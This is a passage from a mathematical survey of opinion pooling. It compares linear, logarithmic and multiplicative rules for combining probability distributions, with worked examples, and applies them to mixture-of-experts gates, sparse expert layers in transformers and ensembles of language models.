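$$P(o \mid E) = \frac{\sum_i w_i P_i(o \cap E)}{\sum_j w_j P_j(E)} = \sum_i \frac{w_i P_i(E)}{\sum_j w_j P_j(E)}\; P_i(o \mid E).$$

The second step uses only $P_i(o \cap E) = P_i(E)\,P_i(o \mid E)$. The result is a linear pool of the updated experts, with the weights that a Bayesian gate sets.

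The same rule applies to graded evidence, with $P_i(E)$ replaced by the probability that expert $i$ gave to the observation. In the table, A and B start with equal weights. The signal in the fourth row appears with probability 0.8 if the outcome is x and 0.4 otherwise.

| Evidence | Probability under A | Probability under B | A's new weight | Pooled x, y, z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.340, 0.320, 0.340 |
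| Not y | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.500 | 0.500, 0, 0.500 |
| Not z | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.727 | 0.515, 0.485, 0 |
| The signal | 0.656 | 0.416 | 0.612 | 0.507, 0.239, 0.254 |
| The answer is x | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.941 | 1, 0, 0 |

The third row contains the weights 8/11 and 3/11 and the restored 17/33 for x. Evidence to which both experts gave the same probability, such as "not y", leaves the weights unchanged. In the last row, the evidence is the answer itself, the strongest evidence possible, and A's new weight is its responsibility, 16/17. The training rule of 1991 is therefore this case of the reweighting identity.

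Evans and Guo (2022), in *Combining Evidence*, use the hidden index to explain the identity. If the index has prior probabilities $w_i$, the new weight of expert $i$ is the posterior probability that the index is $i$. They also place the linear and logarithmic pools in a single family of pools proportional to $(\sum_i w_i p_i^t)^{1/t}$, where $t = 1$ gives the linear pool and the limit as $t$ goes to 0 gives the logarithmic pool. Conditioning any member of the family on data gives a pool with the same $t$ and with weights proportional to $w_i m_i^t$, where $m_i$ is the probability that expert $i$ gave to the data. The logarithmic pool therefore keeps its weights, because $m_i^0 = 1$, while the linear pool needs weights that change with the data.

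### Two kinds of gate

Xu, Jordan and Hinton, in *An Alternative Model for Mixtures of Experts* (1994), proposed a gate of Bayesian form, mainly to make training easier. They trained mixtures with expectation–maximization, a method that alternates between computing the responsibilities and refitting each part of the model to the cases weighted by them. Refitting a softmax gate has no exact solution and requires a second optimization inside each step. They replaced it with

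$$g_i(c) = \frac{\alpha_i\, P(c \mid \nu_i)}{\sum_j \alpha_j\, P(c \mid \nu_j)},$$

where $\alpha_i$ is expert $i$'s prior share and $P(c \mid \nu_i)$ is a probability density, typically Gaussian, over the inputs that belong to that expert. The formula is Bayes' rule for the hidden index with the input as evidence. Each refit now has an exact solution, and on a small test problem with two experts, training took about a quarter of the arithmetic.

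They also used the gate to combine two existing classifiers, training only the gate. This is opinion pooling in the ordinary sense. The classifiers were right on 89.2% and 92.7% of the test cases, and the combination on 99.0%.

A softmax can produce any positive weights, and Xu and colleagues give the scores that make a softmax gate identical to the gate in their 1994 model. If the model's Gaussians all have the same spread, those scores are linear functions of the input. Conversely, one can rewrite any softmax gate with linear scores as Bayes' rule for some set of Gaussians, but those Gaussians need not resemble the actual inputs. The 1994 model is trained to fit the inputs as well as the answers, whereas a softmax gate is trained only to help predict the answers.

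Suppose the input gains an extra piece $e$, so that the gate computes $g_i(c, e)$ instead of $g_i(c)$. If the density for the longer input is consistent with the density for the shorter one, the 1994 gate multiplies each weight by $P(e \mid c, \nu_i)$ and rescales. This has the form of a Bayesian update, but the probability comes from the gate's model of inputs rather than the expert's distribution over outcomes. If $e$ is the information that z is false, A's distribution already gives it probability 0.96 and B's gives it 0.36, but the model doesn't require the gate to use those probabilities.

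An ordinary softmax gate is even less constrained, because its weights with and without the news are two separate outputs of a network. To agree with Bayes' rule, A's score minus B's must rise by $\ln(0.96/0.36)$, or about 0.98, when the news arrives. The gate can do this, but it can also leave the weights equal, which gives x a probability of 0.389, or move them towards B. The experts also have to update correctly on the news, and training does not guarantee that either.

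Log loss pushes the system toward coherence, because the lowest possible expected loss comes from forecasting the true conditional probabilities, which agree with one another. A flexible enough system, trained on plenty of inputs with and without the news, should therefore end up with nearly coherent outputs. Even then, only the pooled output has to be coherent, since different combinations of weights and experts can produce the same pool. On inputs unlike the training data, even the pooled output isn't guaranteed to be coherent.

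### Bayesian model averaging

Bayesian model averaging applies the reweighting identity to whole data sets. The statistician multiplies each model's prior probability by the probability that the model assigned to the data, then rescales the products to sum to one. These posterior probabilities act as the gate, weighting the models' predictions in a linear pool.

In Bayesian model averaging, the hidden index identifies the single model assumed to have produced all the data, so the weights carry over from one observation to the next. In the 1991 mixture of experts, each case has its own index, so the responsibilities for one case affect the weights for the next only through training.

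Suppose A and B are models of a repeatable process, with equal weights at the start, and the first outcome is x. Under model averaging, A's weight becomes 16/17 and the probability that the second outcome is also x rises from 0.34 to 0.605. After two x's in a row, A's weight is 0.996. Under the mixture, a new expert is responsible each time, and the probability of another x stays at 0.34. The two methods agree about every single outcome at the start but disagree about sequences. They give two x's in a row probabilities of 0.206 and 0.116. (The same choice arises when the experts are language models that predict a text word by word.)

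As data accumulate, model averaging normally puts nearly all its weight on one model, so it ends up close to dictatorial pooling. This is right if one of the models is true. If different models suit different cases, the mixture is the better description because it can keep weight on several models.

The index sometimes stays the same across several inputs, as when they come from one speaker, whose voice does not change between words. For each new speaker, Nowlan and Hinton used one utterance of each of three vowels to select an expert. They then used that expert for the speaker's remaining 17 utterances, and it misclassified 6.4% of them. A mixture whose gate received only the sound frequencies misclassified 15.1% of utterances by unfamiliar speakers, though the test sets differed. Nowlan and Hinton's method resembles model averaging, but it picks one expert instead of shifting the weights.

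### The clash with conditionalization

Philosophers have used the failure of fixed weights to argue against averaging altogether. In *A Theory Of Bayesian Groups*, Dietrich (2016) makes the usual assumption that a group's probabilities at any moment depend only on its members' probabilities at that moment. He also requires that the group reach the same result whether it pools or updates first. Weighted averages fail this test, and Dietrich calls the failure "a death penalty for the averaging rule".

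"Groupthink", a 2015 paper by Russell and colleagues, prompted Dietrich's own. He reports that they support the requirement with a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair to the group but together guarantee a loss. To see how one works in the running example, suppose the group keeps equal weights on A and B whatever happens.

1. A bookmaker sells the group a ticket that pays 1 if the outcome is x, with a refund if it is z. The fair price is the group's probability for x given that z is false, which is 17/33.
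2. He also sells it a ticket that pays 25/198 if the outcome is not z. The group gives "not z" a probability of 0.66, so the fair price is 1/12.
3. If the outcome is z, he refunds the first ticket and the second is worthless. The group has lost 1/12.
4. If the news is that z is false, the second ticket pays 25/198. The group now averages its members' updated opinions and values the first ticket at only 7/18, so he buys it back at that price. The group loses 17/33 − 7/18 = 25/198 on it, which cancels the payout, and it has again lost 1/12.

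With a Bayesian gate, the group still values the first ticket at 17/33 after the news, and the scheme stops working.

One of the defences of fixed weights that Dietrich mentions replaces Bayes' rule with imaging, which moves the probability of an excluded outcome to the most similar remaining outcome. If y is the outcome most like z, ruling out z turns A into (0.64, 0.36, 0) and B into (0.04, 0.96, 0). Their average is (0.34, 0.66, 0), and imaging the pooled distribution gives the same result. The order of averaging and imaging never matters, but this defence doesn't help anyone who thinks people should follow Bayes' rule when they learn a fact.

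The moving gate is a better answer for evidence that everyone shares, but it gives up Dietrich's starting assumption that a group's probabilities depend only on its members' current probabilities. Suppose two experts currently hold (2/3, 1/3, 0) and (1/9, 8/9, 0). If they are A and B after learning that z is false, the pool should give x probability 17/33. If they have held these opinions all along with equal weights, it should give x probability 7/18. The members' current probabilities are the same in both cases, so the group also has to remember its weights to get both answers right. This is easy for a machine, which only has to store a few more numbers, but it is a larger concession for a philosopher who wants a group's beliefs to consist only of its members' beliefs.

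Reweighting also cannot handle private evidence. Suppose only A learns that z is false, and B still gives z a probability of 0.64. Dietrich's stricter axiom requires the group to update on anything that any member learns, so the group should give z a probability of zero. A linear pool does that only if B's weight drops to zero, which would discard B's other beliefs.

Learning from the opinions themselves raises a similar problem. Baccelli and Stewart (2020), in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, consider people who start from a common prior, receive private information and announce their updated probabilities. A Bayesian listener treats the announcements as evidence. Suppose the prior assigns 1/3 to each of x, y and z. One person can learn only whether z is false, and announces (1/2, 1/2, 0). The other can learn only whether x is false, and announces (0, 1/2, 1/2). The listener can infer that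 the outcome is y. A linear pool gives y a probability of 1/2 whatever the weights are, and the Bayesian gate does not help, because it changes only when evidence arrives from outside the group. Baccelli and Stewart cite a general result that, with a common prior and positive weights, linear pooling cannot match the Bayesian listener except in trivial cases.

How much a listener can learn also depends on how much the experts' information overlaps. In *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, Jacobs shows that $m$ dependent experts provide as much information as $k \le m$ independent ones. The mixture formula has no term for this dependence. This omission doesn't matter if exactly one expert applies to each case, but it is serious if several experts report on the same fact.

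Bayes' rule also doesn't determine the gate's initial weights. Genest and McConway (1990), in *Allocating the weights in the linear opinion pool*, found several competing interpretations of these weights in the literature. One is that a weight is the probability that the expert's model is true. Evans and Guo think this interpretation does not really apply when the experts share a model of the data and differ only in their priors. They treat a weight as the combiner's belief about how well that expert's prior represents appropriate opinion, compared with the others.

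A trained mixture can estimate its starting weights from data. In the model of Xu and colleagues, each refit sets an expert's prior share $\alpha_i$ to its average responsibility over the training cases. This share estimates how often that expert is the right one, and the estimate is reliable only to the extent that new cases resemble the training cases.

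## Products of experts as logarithmic pooling

Hinton's plain product and the logarithmic pool both use the formula $\prod_i p_i^{w_i}$, normalized. The exponents are all one in the product and sum to one in the pool. In *Dual Boundary Condition Inference*, a study of rules that multiply two distributions, Razo and Cohen (2026) warn against treating the product and the pool as the same. The right exponents depend on whether the experts based their opinions on the same evidence or different evidence.

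### The product is a sharpened pool

If the exponents $w_i$ sum to $s$, the formula gives the same result as taking a logarithmic pool with weights $w_i/s$, raising its probabilities to the power $s$ and rescaling them. The plain product of two experts is therefore their equally weighted logarithmic pool, squared and rescaled. Squaring the pool of A and B, (0.25, 0.50, 0.25), gives 0.0625, 0.25 and 0.0625, and dividing by their sum gives 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6.

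The sharpening grows with the number of experts. If expert A assigns x twice the probability of y, the logarithmic pool of ten copies of A also gives odds of 2 to 1, but their plain product gives odds of 1,024 to 1.

Raising probabilities to a positive power never changes their order, so the plain product and the logarithmic pool always agree on the most probable outcome. Razo and Cohen show that they can still rank groups of outcomes differently. Suppose that multiplying two experts' probabilities for four outcomes gives numbers in the proportions 0.9, 0.01, 0.3 and 0.3. Under the plain product, the first pair has a higher total than the second, 0.91 to 0.60. The logarithmic pool takes the square root of each number before adding, which puts the second pair ahead, 1.095 to 1.049. The choice of rule therefore makes no difference to a classifier that reports only its top label, but it can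 matter to one that first adds up the probabilities of related labels.

The exponents also matter less when the experts are trained together. Raising a softmax expert's distribution to the power $w$ has the same effect as multiplying its logits by $w$, which its last layer can learn to do. Hinton trains the product as a whole, so an exponent of 1/2 instead of 1 would mainly change the scale of the logits that the experts learn. The choice of exponent matters for experts whose distributions mean something on their own, such as models that different people trained separately.

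### Evidence that every expert sees

If every expert receives evidence with the likelihood function $L$, updating before pooling multiplies the pool by $L^s$, where $s$ is the sum of the experts' exponents, and updating afterwards multiplies it by $L$. The logarithmic pool is externally Bayesian because its exponents sum to 1. Evidence that only rules outcomes out has likelihoods of 0 and 1, so $L^s = L$ for any positive $s$, and the plain product also gives the correct result. The plain product counts graded evidence once per expert. With ten experts, evidence that is twice as likely under x as under z would multiply the odds of x against z by 1,024 instead of 2. Component models usually receive the same input, so multiplying the outputs of separately trained models risks this overcounting.

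### Evidence that only one expert sees

Suppose only A sees the evidence. A's odds of x against z double, but the logarithmic pool's odds rise by a factor of only $\sqrt{2}$, because A has half the weight. If A had shared the evidence after pooling, the group's odds would have doubled.

Dietrich and List introduce an axiom, individualwise Bayesianity, that forbids this discrepancy. It requires that evidence have the same effect whether one expert receives it before pooling or the whole group receives it afterwards:

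$$F(p_1, \dots, p_i^L, \dots, p_n) = F(p_1, \dots, p_n)^L \quad \text{for every expert } i.$$

They prove that, for experts who give every outcome a positive probability, the only rules that satisfy this are the multiplicative ones,

$$F(p_1, \dots, p_n)(o) \propto p_0(o) \prod_i p_i(o),$$

where $p_0$ is a fixed distribution that they call the calibrating function. The proof builds the experts' opinions up from nothing. If every expert starts with the uniform distribution, the rule returns some distribution; call it $p_0$. Expert A's actual opinion is what the uniform distribution becomes after an update on a likelihood function equal to A's probabilities. By the axiom, giving A that opinion multiplies the pooled result by $p_A$. Giving B its opinion multiplies the result by $p_B$, and so on through the list. If one also requires that uniform experts produce a uniform pool, $p_0$ is uniform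 and the rule is the plain product.

No pooling rule can satisfy both individualwise Bayesianity and external Bayesianity. If all $n$ experts receive evidence with the same likelihood function $L$, applying individualwise Bayesianity to each expert in turn multiplies the pooled result by $L^n$, while external Bayesianity requires multiplying it by $L$ only once.

Razo and Cohen show the same split for two experts with equal exponents. Each of these four requirements allows only one exponent if it must hold for all distributions and all evidence.

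| Requirement | Exponent for each of two experts |
|---|---|
| Two identical distributions pool to that distribution | 1/2 |
| Evidence that reaches both experts counts once | 1/2 |
| Pooling with a uniform distribution changes nothing | 1 |
| Evidence that reaches one expert counts in full | 1 |

The third row shows a weakness of the logarithmic pool. An expert who knows nothing about the matter may give 1/3 to each of x, y and z. The logarithmic pool of this expert and A, with equal weights, is (0.51, 0.36, 0.13), which is much less concentrated than A's distribution. The plain product returns A's distribution unchanged. A logarithmic pool therefore needs a gate, or some other source of weights, that gives uninformed experts less weight.

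### Dividing out the prior

Experts who started from a common prior all carry it in their current opinions, so multiplying those opinions counts the prior $n$ times. Dietrich (2008), in *Bayesian Group Belief*, works out the correction. Let $p$ be the common prior and $E_i$ the private evidence of expert $i$, and suppose that the pieces of evidence are independent given each outcome. Someone who had all the evidence would give outcome $o$ a probability proportional to $p(o) \prod_i P(E_i \mid o)$. By Bayes' rule, $P(E_i \mid o)$ is proportional to $p_i(o)/p(o)$. Substituting gives

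$$F(p_1, \dots, p_n)(o) \propto \frac{\prod_i p_i(o)}{p(o)^{\,n-1}}.$$

The evidence itself has dropped out, so the experts never have to describe it. They need only report their opinions and the prior.

The evidence is unlikely to be independent without conditioning on the outcome. If two jurors each notice signs of guilt in a defendant's behaviour, one juror's evidence makes the other's more likely, because both are more likely if the defendant is guilty. Dietrich assumes only that the jurors' evidence is independent given whether the defendant is guilty. Genest and Schervish (1985), in *Modeling Expert Judgments for Bayesian Updating*, also derive a product formula for experts whose reports are independent given the outcome.

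The correction can be large. Suppose two people both give a hypothesis 70%. If their common prior was 50%, the formula gives 84%. If it was 70%, neither has learned anything on balance, and the answer stays at 70%. If it was 90%, both have found evidence against the hypothesis, and the answer is 38%. In the running example, the opinions of A and B can count for or against y:

| Common prior for x, y, z | Pooled x, y, z |
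|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/6, 2/3, 1/6 |
| 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 |
| 1/6, 2/3, 1/6 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

Only the first row matches the plain product, which is the special case of a uniform prior.

Dietrich and List therefore recommend geometric pooling when the experts have the same information and differ only in how they interpret it. When the information is private apart from some shared background, they recommend multiplying the experts' probabilities and dividing out the background. If the experts also started from different priors, the group can use both rules. It pools the priors geometrically, since those rest on shared information, and then multiplies the result by each expert's ratio of current to prior probability. This leaves no weights to choose, but it requires knowing every expert's prior.

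Many real cases fall between the two. Some evidence may reach several experts but not all, which requires a more complicated, recursive formula, and private evidence may be correlated. Models trained on overlapping data are an example. The evidence they share belongs in the prior, but no one has a distribution that represents exactly that evidence, so a designer would have to estimate it.

### The order of opinions

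Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025), in *Jeffrey Pooling*, argue for the plain product on other grounds. Suppose a voter gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning, then reads a column by someone equally competent and well informed who gives 80%. She combines the two figures into a new probability and adjusts her other opinions by Jeffrey conditioning, which leaves her probabilities given a win and given a loss unchanged. She then reads a second column, about another candidate in another race, and does the same. Pettigrew and Weisberg argue that her final probabilities should not depend on which column she reads first.

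In their example, the voter starts with probability 0.3 that both candidates win, 0.1 that only the first does, 0.2 that only the second does and 0.4 that neither does. Under the plain product, the first column multiplies her probabilities for the two cases in which the first candidate wins by 8 and the other two by 2. After rescaling, her probability that the first candidate wins rises from 40% to 73%. The second columnist gives the second candidate 60%, so the second column multiplies the cases in which that candidate wins by 6 and the others by 4. The voter ends up with a probability of 18/29 that both win, whichever column she reads first. If she uses an equally weighted logarithmic pool instead, her final probability for the second candidate is 0.596 if she reads about that candidate last and 0.636 if she reads about them first. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.592 and 0.627, respectively.

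They prove that the plain product is the only rule that always makes the order irrelevant, among rules that are continuous, treat the two parties alike, return 1/2 when both say 1/2, and increase with one party's opinion when the other says 1/2. The main step is to show that any such rule that makes the order irrelevant must leave an opinion unchanged when pooling it with 1/2. This is the third requirement in Razo and Cohen's table, the one that forces the exponent to be one.

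Pettigrew and Weisberg exclude cases where one party knows more than the other, and they don't claim that the product is always best. Even when both know the same amount, the answer depends on the prior. They point out that the product has the form of Bayes' theorem, with the columnist's 80% and 20% as likelihoods. Treating those numbers as likelihoods is accurate if the columnist started from even odds. If the voter and the columnist both started at 40% and only the columnist has learned anything since, Dietrich's formula gives 80%, not 73%. The argument from order is also weaker for a machine that receives all its experts' distributions at once, because a logarithmic pool that gives each of $n$ experts the weight $1/n$ does not depend on their order.

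### Exponents that change with the input

A gate can set the exponents of a product, just as it sets the weights of a mixture. External Bayesianity relates the result for an input to the result for the same input plus some evidence, so it fails if the gate changes the exponents when the evidence is added.

Suppose the exponents for A and B are 1/2 each, and they move to 3/4 and 1/4 when z is ruled out. Pooling first gives (0.25, 0.50, 0.25), and removing z leaves x with a probability of 1/3. After updating first, A thinks x is twice as likely as y and B thinks it is one eighth as likely. With the new exponents, the pooled odds are $2^{3/4} \times (1/8)^{1/4} = 1$, so x has a probability of 1/2. In general, moving the exponents by $\Delta w_i$ changes the pooled log-odds of x against y by

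$$\sum_i \Delta w_i \log \frac{p_i(x)}{p_i(y)}.$$

If the exponents still sum to one, this is zero whenever the experts agree on the odds. A small change in the gate has a larger effect the more they disagree.

A linear pool has the opposite problem, because its weights have to change. The table shows the probability of x once z is known to be false, for different weights on A.

| Weight on A after the news | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
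|---|---|---|
| 1/2, unchanged | 0.389 | 0.333 |
| 8/11, set by a Bayesian gate | 0.515 | 0.484 |
| 3/4 | 0.528 | 0.500 |
| *Result of pooling before the news* | *0.515* | *0.333* |

The linear pool matches the bottom row only with the Bayesian gate, and the logarithmic pool matches it only with the weights unchanged. Adding a Bayesian gate to a logarithmic pool therefore makes it less coherent. This assumes that the experts update correctly. If one does not update on new evidence, shifting weight away from it may improve the pool.

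The characterization by Genest and colleagues allows one exception, a rule whose weights depend on the experts' opinions but never change under a shared update. Before rescaling, a shared update multiplies every expert's probability for an outcome by the same number. The ratio of A's probability to B's therefore changes by the same factor for every outcome. Here the ratios are 16 for x, 1 for y and 1/16 for z. The weights may depend on these ratios, up to a common factor, and on nothing else about the opinions.

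This rules out some natural gates, such as one that gives more weight to the more confident expert. A signal that appears with probability 0.8 under x, 0.1 under y and 0.05 under z makes B's distribution uniform and turns A's into (0.938, 0.059, 0.004). The reverse signal, with probabilities 0.05, 0.1 and 0.8, makes A's distribution uniform and B confident of z. Shared evidence can thus make either expert the more confident one, but an externally Bayesian rule has to give A the same weight in both cases.

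### One expert's zero

If one expert assigns an outcome zero probability, so do both the plain product and the logarithmic pool. If every outcome gets a zero from at least one expert, neither rule yields a distribution. Hinton wanted the product to be this strict, so that an image that satisfies one expert's constraint but breaks another's is improbable.

Softmax experts cannot give an exact zero, but an overconfident one can come close. Suppose nine experts give a label probability 0.9 and a tenth gives it almost zero. A linear pool with equal weights still gives the label about 0.81. Both the plain product and a logarithmic pool with equal weights put it below 1/2 once the tenth expert's probability drops below $1/9^9$, or about one in 387 million. A difference of about 20 between two of the tenth expert's logits is enough to produce a probability that low.

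The running example shows the same effect on a smaller scale. If B lowers its probability for x from 0.04 to 0.0004 and moves the difference to z, the linear pool's probability for x falls only from 0.34 to 0.32, while the logarithmic pool's falls from 0.25 to 0.03 and the plain product's from 0.17 to 0.002. If x then occurs, B's overconfidence raises the logarithmic pool's log loss from 1.39 to 3.44.

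Heskes, in *Selecting weighting factors in logarithmic opinion pools*, replies that the veto is a drawback only if the individual distributions "are not carefully estimated". Baccelli and Stewart even treat the veto as an argument for logarithmic pooling. They consider people who start from a common prior and each learn, truthfully, that some outcomes are impossible. If two people between them rule out x and z, leaving only y, the logarithmic pool gives y a probability of 1, as a Bayesian listener would, and avoids the linear pool's error.

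They prove that geometric pooling, with nonzero weights that sum to one, is the only rule that always gives the Bayesian answer in this setting. If anyone gives an outcome zero probability, the pool does too. On the remaining outcomes, every posterior is proportional to the common prior, so their geometric average is too. The pool is therefore correct for any such weights, even if the best-informed person has the smallest one.

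The plain product lacks this property. If the prior makes one of the remaining outcomes three times as likely as another, the plain product of two experts makes it nine times as likely. Dividing out the prior restores the ratio to 3 to 1, so here Dietrich's formula and the geometric pool agree even though the evidence is private. They agree because the evidence is all-or-nothing, and they differ when it is graded.

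A geometric pool can also give an event a probability outside the experts' range. In an example from Baccelli and Stewart, two people start with equal probabilities for four outcomes. One learns that the fourth is false, and the other learns that only the first and fourth are possible. They then give the event "first or third" probabilities of 2/3 and 1/2, and the pool correctly gives it 1. In their setting, this happens exactly when the group together knows more than any one member.

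The theorem requires everyone to announce a whole distribution, to know what the others could have learned, and to have received no false information. An overconfident expert violates the last condition. The theorem also doesn't cover A and B, or softmax experts in general, because they rule nothing out. In this setting, people who rule nothing out have learned nothing, so they would all still hold the common prior.

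### Error and disagreement

Heskes also shows exactly how much a logarithmic pool gains from combining experts. If $q$ is the true distribution, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_{\log}) = \sum_i w_i\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_i) - \sum_i w_i\, \mathrm{KL}(p_{\log} \,\|\, p_i).$$

The pool's error is the experts' average error minus a term that measures their disagreement, which Heskes calls the ambiguity. Since $\log p_{\log} = \sum_i w_i \log p_i - \log Z$, the pool's error is the average error plus $\log Z$, and the ambiguity is $-\log Z$. For A and B, $Z$ is 0.64, so the ambiguity is 0.446.

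The ambiguity is never negative and doesn't depend on $q$, so the logarithmic pool of A and B has a log loss 0.446 below the experts' average whichever outcome occurs. The other rules don't give a constant gain.

| Outcome | Experts' average log loss | Logarithmic pool | Linear pool | Plain product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x or z | 1.833 | 1.386 | 1.079 | 1.792 |
| y | 1.139 | 0.693 | 1.139 | 0.405 |

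The linear pool also never does worse than the experts' average, but its gain varies with the outcome and is zero when the experts assign the same probability to the outcome that occurs. The plain product has no such guarantee. If z occurs, two copies of A have an average log loss of 3.22, but their product has a log loss of 5.77. The logarithmic pool can still do worse than the best expert. If x occurs, its loss is 1.386, while A's is 0.446.

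The decomposition also gives Heskes a way to choose the weights, a choice he calls the main problem for both kinds of pool. The best weights favour experts that have small errors and disagree with one another. The exact ambiguity is a complicated function of the weights, but if the experts are fairly close, it is about half the weighted average of the KL divergences between pairs of experts, a quadratic function that standard methods can optimize. Even for experts as far apart as A and B, the approximation is 0.416 and the exact value is 0.446.

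Heskes sketches the procedure for networks trained on different random resamplings of one data set. The optimal solution usually gives many networks a weight of zero, which saves computation but can rely too much on noisy estimates of each network's error. He therefore suggests repeating the optimization for about 20 plausible sets of error estimates and averaging the weights. The averaged weights are the same for every input, so the pool remains externally Bayesian.

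## What language models average: hidden vectors, logits, tokens and sequences

In pooling theory, each expert has a distribution over outcomes, and a rule combines those distributions once. Language models fit this description loosely, because they produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and compute each token's probability through dozens of layers. A designer can combine experts after the softmax, just before it, or many layers earlier, and can do so at every token or once for a whole text. These choices lead to different rules.

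### Before or after the softmax

Averaging the experts' probabilities after the softmax is linear pooling, and averaging their logits before the softmax is logarithmic pooling. Logits can replace log-probabilities here because, for each expert, the two differ only by a constant that cancels in the softmax. Tammet and colleagues state the equivalence for binary predictions, but it holds for any number of outcomes.

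In the running example, A's base-2 logits for x, y and z are 4, 3 and 0, and B's are 0, 3 and 4. Averaging them gives 2, 3 and 2, so the probabilities are proportional to 4, 8 and 4, and y is the most likely at 0.50. Averaging the probabilities instead makes y the least likely at 0.32. Adding 10 to each of B's logits would change the average to 7, 8 and 7, but y would still get 0.50.

Lee and colleagues claim more broadly that, in any network ending in a linear layer and a softmax, "any additive decomposition of the logits" corresponds exactly to logarithmic pooling. Their examples include ensembles, products of experts and multi-head architectures. The claim is true but weaker than it seems, because adding the logits of $n$ experts gives their plain product. That sum is a logarithmic pool only of experts whose logits are $n$ times those of the original experts.

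The decomposition also isn't unique. The logits 2, 3 and 2 are the average of A's and B's, but they are also the average of 4, 3, 4 and 0, 3, 0, the logits of experts with distributions (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). The match with pooling is therefore informative only if the parts have their own distributions for some other reason, such as being separately trained models.

### Inside a sparse expert layer

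The experts in most large language models are small networks inside a layer. In a transformer, the architecture behind these models, each token has a hidden vector, a list of numbers that every layer updates. A sparse expert layer has a gate, usually called a router, that runs only a few of its experts for each token and adds up their output vectors. If $r$ is the vector that enters the layer, the updated vector is

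$$v = r + u + \sum_{i \in S} g_i\, e_i,$$

where $S$ is the set of experts that the gate selects, $e_i$ is the output vector of expert $i$, $g_i$ is its weight, and $u$ is the output of any shared experts, which run for every token.

DeepSeek (2026) describes such a design for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token. Each of its 61 layers has one shared expert and 384 routed experts, six of which run per token. The hidden vector has 7,168 entries. The gate computes its scores with the square root of softplus, a smooth function that is always positive. In the first three layers, a fixed hash of the token's identity picks the experts instead, regardless of the surrounding text. Smaller open models also run only a few of their experts per layer. GPT-OSS-20B runs 4 of 32, and Qwen3-30B-A3B runs 8 of 128 (*When Are Experts Misrouted?*,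 2026).

The gate's choice of experts depends on more than how reliable each one is. DeepSeek's training adjusts a bias for each expert to balance the load, so the gate can pass over an expert because it already receives too many tokens. When the training loss spikes, training also temporarily uses selections computed with an earlier version of the network.

In the last layer, the sum of vectors can be an opinion pool. Suppose the weights $g_i$ sum to one and the vector $v$ passes through only a linear map before the softmax. Then $v = \sum_i g_i v_i$, where $v_i = r + u + e_i$ is the vector the layer would produce if expert $i$ had all the weight. A linear map preserves averages, so the logits for $v$ are the weighted average of the logits for the $v_i$. The output is therefore a logarithmic pool, even though the architecture is called a mixture of experts. If the weights sum to $G \neq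 1$, the product has one more factor, the distribution computed from $r + u$, with exponent $1 - G$, which is negative if $G$ exceeds one.

A single hidden number $h$ can reproduce the running example. Let the base-2 logits of x, y and z be $2h - 1$, $0$ and $-2h - 1$. Then $h = 1$ gives A's distribution and $h = -1$ gives B's. Averaging these two values of $h$ gives $h = 0$, which produces the logarithmic pool (0.25, 0.50, 0.25). No value of $h$ gives the linear pool, because $p(x)\,p(z)$ is always a quarter of $p(y)^2$, whereas in the linear pool it is 1.13 times $p(y)^2$.

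Transformers usually normalize the hidden vector before the last linear map. A common method, which DeepSeek uses, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries. Writing $\rho(v)$ for the root mean square and $U$ for the linear map, the logits become

$$U\,\frac{v}{\rho(v)} = \sum_i \frac{g_i\,\rho(v_i)}{\rho(v)}\; U\,\frac{v_i}{\rho(v_i)}.$$

The terms on the right are the logits that each expert would produce alone, so the result is still a product of experts, with exponents $g_i\,\rho(v_i)/\rho(v)$. By the triangle inequality, these exponents sum to at least one, with equality only if all the $v_i$ point in the same direction.

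For example, suppose A has the hidden vector (1, 1) and B has (−1, 1), and a vector $(v_1, v_2)$ gives x, y and z the base-2 logits $2v_1 - v_2$, $0$ and $-2v_1 - v_2$. Each expert alone again produces its usual distribution. The average vector is (0, 1), which normalization stretches to (0, 1.41). The probability of y is then 0.57, between the logarithmic pool's 0.50 and the plain product's 0.67. With normalization, the last layer therefore computes a product that becomes sharper as the experts' vectors diverge, rather than a linear or logarithmic pool. The experts' vectors all share the term $r + u$, so if that term is large compared with the experts' own outputs, the logarithmic pool is a good approximation.

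Even this description fails for earlier layers, because the layers above them are nonlinear and attention, which passes information between positions in the text, lets one token's hidden vector affect predictions about later tokens. One could assign each expert a distribution by running the rest of the network with that expert alone, but these distributions do not determine the network's output.

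Suppose a later layer squares $h$, and the final logits are $h^2$, $0$ and $-3h^2$. An expert that outputs $h = 1$ and an expert that outputs $h = -1$ each lead to A's distribution when they run alone, but averaging their outputs gives $h = 0$, which makes all three outcomes equally likely. If both experts output $h = 1$, each still leads to A's distribution alone, and so does their average. Averaging hidden vectors can therefore give two different results for the same pair of distributions, which no pooling rule can do.

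He and colleagues treat the experts in such a layer as candidate predictors whose outputs the gate averages. They prove that a layer of constant experts keeps the approximating power described earlier even if the gate runs only a fixed number $K$ of them on each input. That theorem concerns functions, so it applies to hidden layers, whereas the axioms of opinion pooling don't apply to vectors that aren't probabilities.

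### Combining the outputs of language models

Combining the next-token distributions of whole language models is real opinion pooling. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that most such methods average the probabilities, with or without weights. When the models have different vocabularies, GaC maps each model's distribution onto the union of the vocabularies before averaging, while UniTE saves computation by using only the union of each model's most probable tokens.

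Chan and colleagues instead convert each model into a distribution over byte strings, adding up the probabilities of all the token sequences that spell the same string. For a linear pool over whole texts, this conversion can happen before or after pooling with the same result, because the linear pool satisfies marginalization, but the order matters for a logarithmic pool. If two models assign a string the same total probability but divide it differently among the token sequences, multiplying sequence by sequence gives the string less weight than multiplying the totals.

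A single network can also average probabilities by computing several softmax distributions for the next token and weighting them with a gate. This mixture of softmaxes is a linear pool, and it can produce distributions that no single hidden vector $h$ can, such as (0.34, 0.32, 0.34).

Other systems multiply distributions. In *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026), one model generates several chains of reasoning about a question, and the method multiplies the answer distributions the model gives after each chain. This is a plain product of opinions from the same model on the same question, so by design it sharpens whatever the chains have in common.

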